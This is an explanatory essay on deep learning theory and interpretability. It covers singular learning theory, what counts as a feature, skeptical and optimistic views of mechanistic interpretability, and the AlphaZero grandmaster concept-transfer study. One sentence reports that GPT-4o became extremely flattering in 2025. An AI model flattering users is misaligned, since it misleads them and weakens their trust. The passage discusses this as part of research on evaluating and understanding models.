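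Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, has a similar goal but uses different mathematics. It doesn't follow one network through training. It considers all possible weights at once and gives more probability to those that fit the data. The most probable region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest value of

F = nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of examples, L is the lowest loss in the region and λ measures the region's complexity. In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, λ is d/2. It can be much lower in a neural network, because many changes to the weights make no difference to the output. In the two-weight network with a nonzero target, doubling v and halving w changes nothing, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

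Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 50.

| Examples | F for the simple region | F for the complex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 395 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 961 |

With more data, the preferred solution changes abruptly from the simple one to the complex one. Researchers who use this theory look for similar jumps during the training of real networks. The two kinds of jump aren't guaranteed to correspond, because gradient descent follows a single path and doesn't compare all the alternatives. λ can help detect that a network has changed its solution, but it doesn't identify the new one. Simon and colleagues regard singular learning theory as another attempt at the theory they want.

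### A word without a definition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have not agreed on a formal definition of the features they search for. *Toy Models of Superposition* considered several. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so does an arbitrary combination such as "contains a cat or was taken on a Tuesday". If a feature has to be something people can name, the definition excludes any concept that people don't yet have. A feature could also be a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron, but applying that definition would require training the larger network. Theorists of training use the word differently again, calling any substantial change in a network's internal representations "feature learning", whether or not anyone can say what the network has learned.

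Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that researchers often make about features and circuits. There is some evidence for each, but also a reason for caution.

| Assumption | Meaning | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Features are directions in the activations | Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle |
| Locality | Features and circuits occupy particular parts of the network | Other heads took over when researchers ablated GPT-2's name movers |
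| Sparsity | Each feature or circuit matters for only a few inputs | Sparse autoencoders favour sparse descriptions whether or not the network is sparse |
| Compositionality | Networks build complex computations from simpler, separate ones | Sharing neurons between tasks can speed up learning |

These assumptions may well hold for some networks and fail for others. A mathematical theory could establish when each holds, ideally by deriving it from the training rule and the data. For now, a researcher who fails to find a circuit often can't tell whether the method was too weak or the circuit wasn't there.

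### Where the data comes in

The training rule alone cannot explain why a network has a neuron that responds to cats, because the same rule also trains networks whose training data contains no cats. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Deep learning must therefore rely on something that real images and texts have in common, and theorists have only a rough idea of what that is.

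Researchers do know some regularities in language. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so if the most common word in a long text appears 60,000 times, the hundredth most common appears about 600 times. But shuffling all the words would destroy the text's meaning without changing these numbers. A theory of what a language model learns needs to describe the structure that shuffling destroys.

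A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues that theorists should concentrate on data, because sophisticated theories of training have contributed so little to the best language models. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is much less clear how to work this out from the loss functions for the three tasks. The post's author replies that the learner matters too, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues also think that theories of both the learner and the data are necessary, and they include a theory of data in their programme.

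Work on modular addition has come closest to deriving a meaningful concept from the equations of training. Theory predicts that certain small networks will learn waves one after another, and people can recognise those waves as rotations about a circle. The derivation is possible because an exact formula describes the task. Nobody has such a formula for recognising cats, so a theorist could derive everything about a neuron's weights without showing that it detects cats.

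### Could the explanation be short?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody understands such systems by tracing each part. A driver often can't explain choosing one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed. They see no reason to expect simpler explanations for the behaviour of a similarly complex model.

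The main argument against a short explanation of an advanced model is about size. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do it too. A summary also tends to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. For example, "it follows the edge of the road" would have been a good summary of Pomerleau's driving network on every road until it came to a bridge.

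They support this with many disappointing results. In 2023, for instance, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, answered multiple-choice questions. When they changed the format slightly, the parts of the model they had identified explained its behaviour less well.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers this kind of scepticism by pointing out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. This doesn't really answer the argument from size, because a deterministic system can still have no short description. He is more persuasive about the field's track record. Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures to design a better network. Researchers also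 improved an alternative to the transformer after discovering induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far in calling the returns "roughly nonexistent". They also dismiss heat maps in general because some barely change when the network's weights are random, but plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed that test.

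The comparison with the weather also gives some support to those who seek a theory. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules, but they rely on equations for the flow of air, which physicists can derive from how molecules behave on average. Simon and colleagues want equations of that kind for training. They concede that explaining a whole language model from first principles will be very hard, and expect theories of small pieces to be useful first. They also argue that deep learning's practical success is recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop, in reply to those who say that theorists have had decades to succeed.

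A model's size is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything it does. It is a much weaker argument against a short law about averages or a short account of one behaviour, such as how a small transformer closes a quotation. But such a law or account would not necessarily help anyone predict a rare failure.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Simon and colleagues observe that mechanistic interpretability has recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific theory of what happens inside networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, has moved towards the pragmatic camp.

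The pragmatic and ambitious camps judge success differently. If a simple classifier on a model's activations catches more harmful requests than any other method, a pragmatist has reason to use it, even if nobody knows what it is responding to. A researcher in the ambitious camp would worry that it had learned an accidental cue, like the tag on the horse photographs, and would fail when the cue was missing. Whether to use the classifier depends partly on how closely future inputs will resemble the tests.

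Hendrycks and Hiscott also want useful tools, but prefer to work from the top down. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They point out that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. Representation engineering may make circuits unnecessary, but it still depends on the linearity assumption because it usually treats a trait as a direction in the activations.

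Potts is optimistic about interpretability but admits that he can't yet name a clear success for it in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit to find the cause or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

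### Does anyone have to understand it?

An explanation can be correct without being intelligible. A theory might identify everything a network represents but express it in concepts that nobody has. Experiments could help determine whether people can learn such concepts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach some to chess grandmasters. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction v in the network's activations, and looked for one that separates the continuation AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects:

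minimise Σ|vᵢ|, so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected continuations. Minimising the sum keeps v simple. For some concepts the inequality is reversed, because the plan is to avoid something.

The researchers tested each of these directions on an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating its concept. They trained this version on some of the positions and checked whether it improved on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second test removed 27.1% of the rest because directions from human games could describe them as well as directions from AlphaZero's own games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

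Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the concepts. They were shown AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but given no verbal description of the concepts, before trying new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position weakened the black king, which allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen later and still come out ahead. Players know the trick of provoking a weakness, but they rarely sacrifice a queen for a long-term advantage.

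The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a player who found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected it in a later puzzle on the same concept. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because this mix of gains, ties and losses across 13 concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still not be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error implies.

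The study also had no control group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced were already doing so. Even if the players learned the concepts, they learned what AlphaZero's knowledge is useful for without learning how the network computes it. The researchers also struggled to put the concepts into words.

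Physicists, unlike chess players, need to explain their solutions as well as find them. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who researches AI in physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. According to *Media Monitor*, which summarises a book excerpt in MIT Technology Review, he finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and he calls the prospect a "dystopia of future science". But he thinks new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

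Krenn and Champion (2026) describe an encouraging example: Theseus, an algorithm that designs quantum-optics experiments as graphs and removes every part that isn't needed. One of its designs produces a pair of entangled particles along with a signal that the attempt has worked. The researchers immediately saw why the design worked, and extended the idea to particles with more than two possible states. They could do this because Theseus searches for solutions in a form that people had chosen for its clarity, whereas AlphaZero learned its own internal representation of chess positions.
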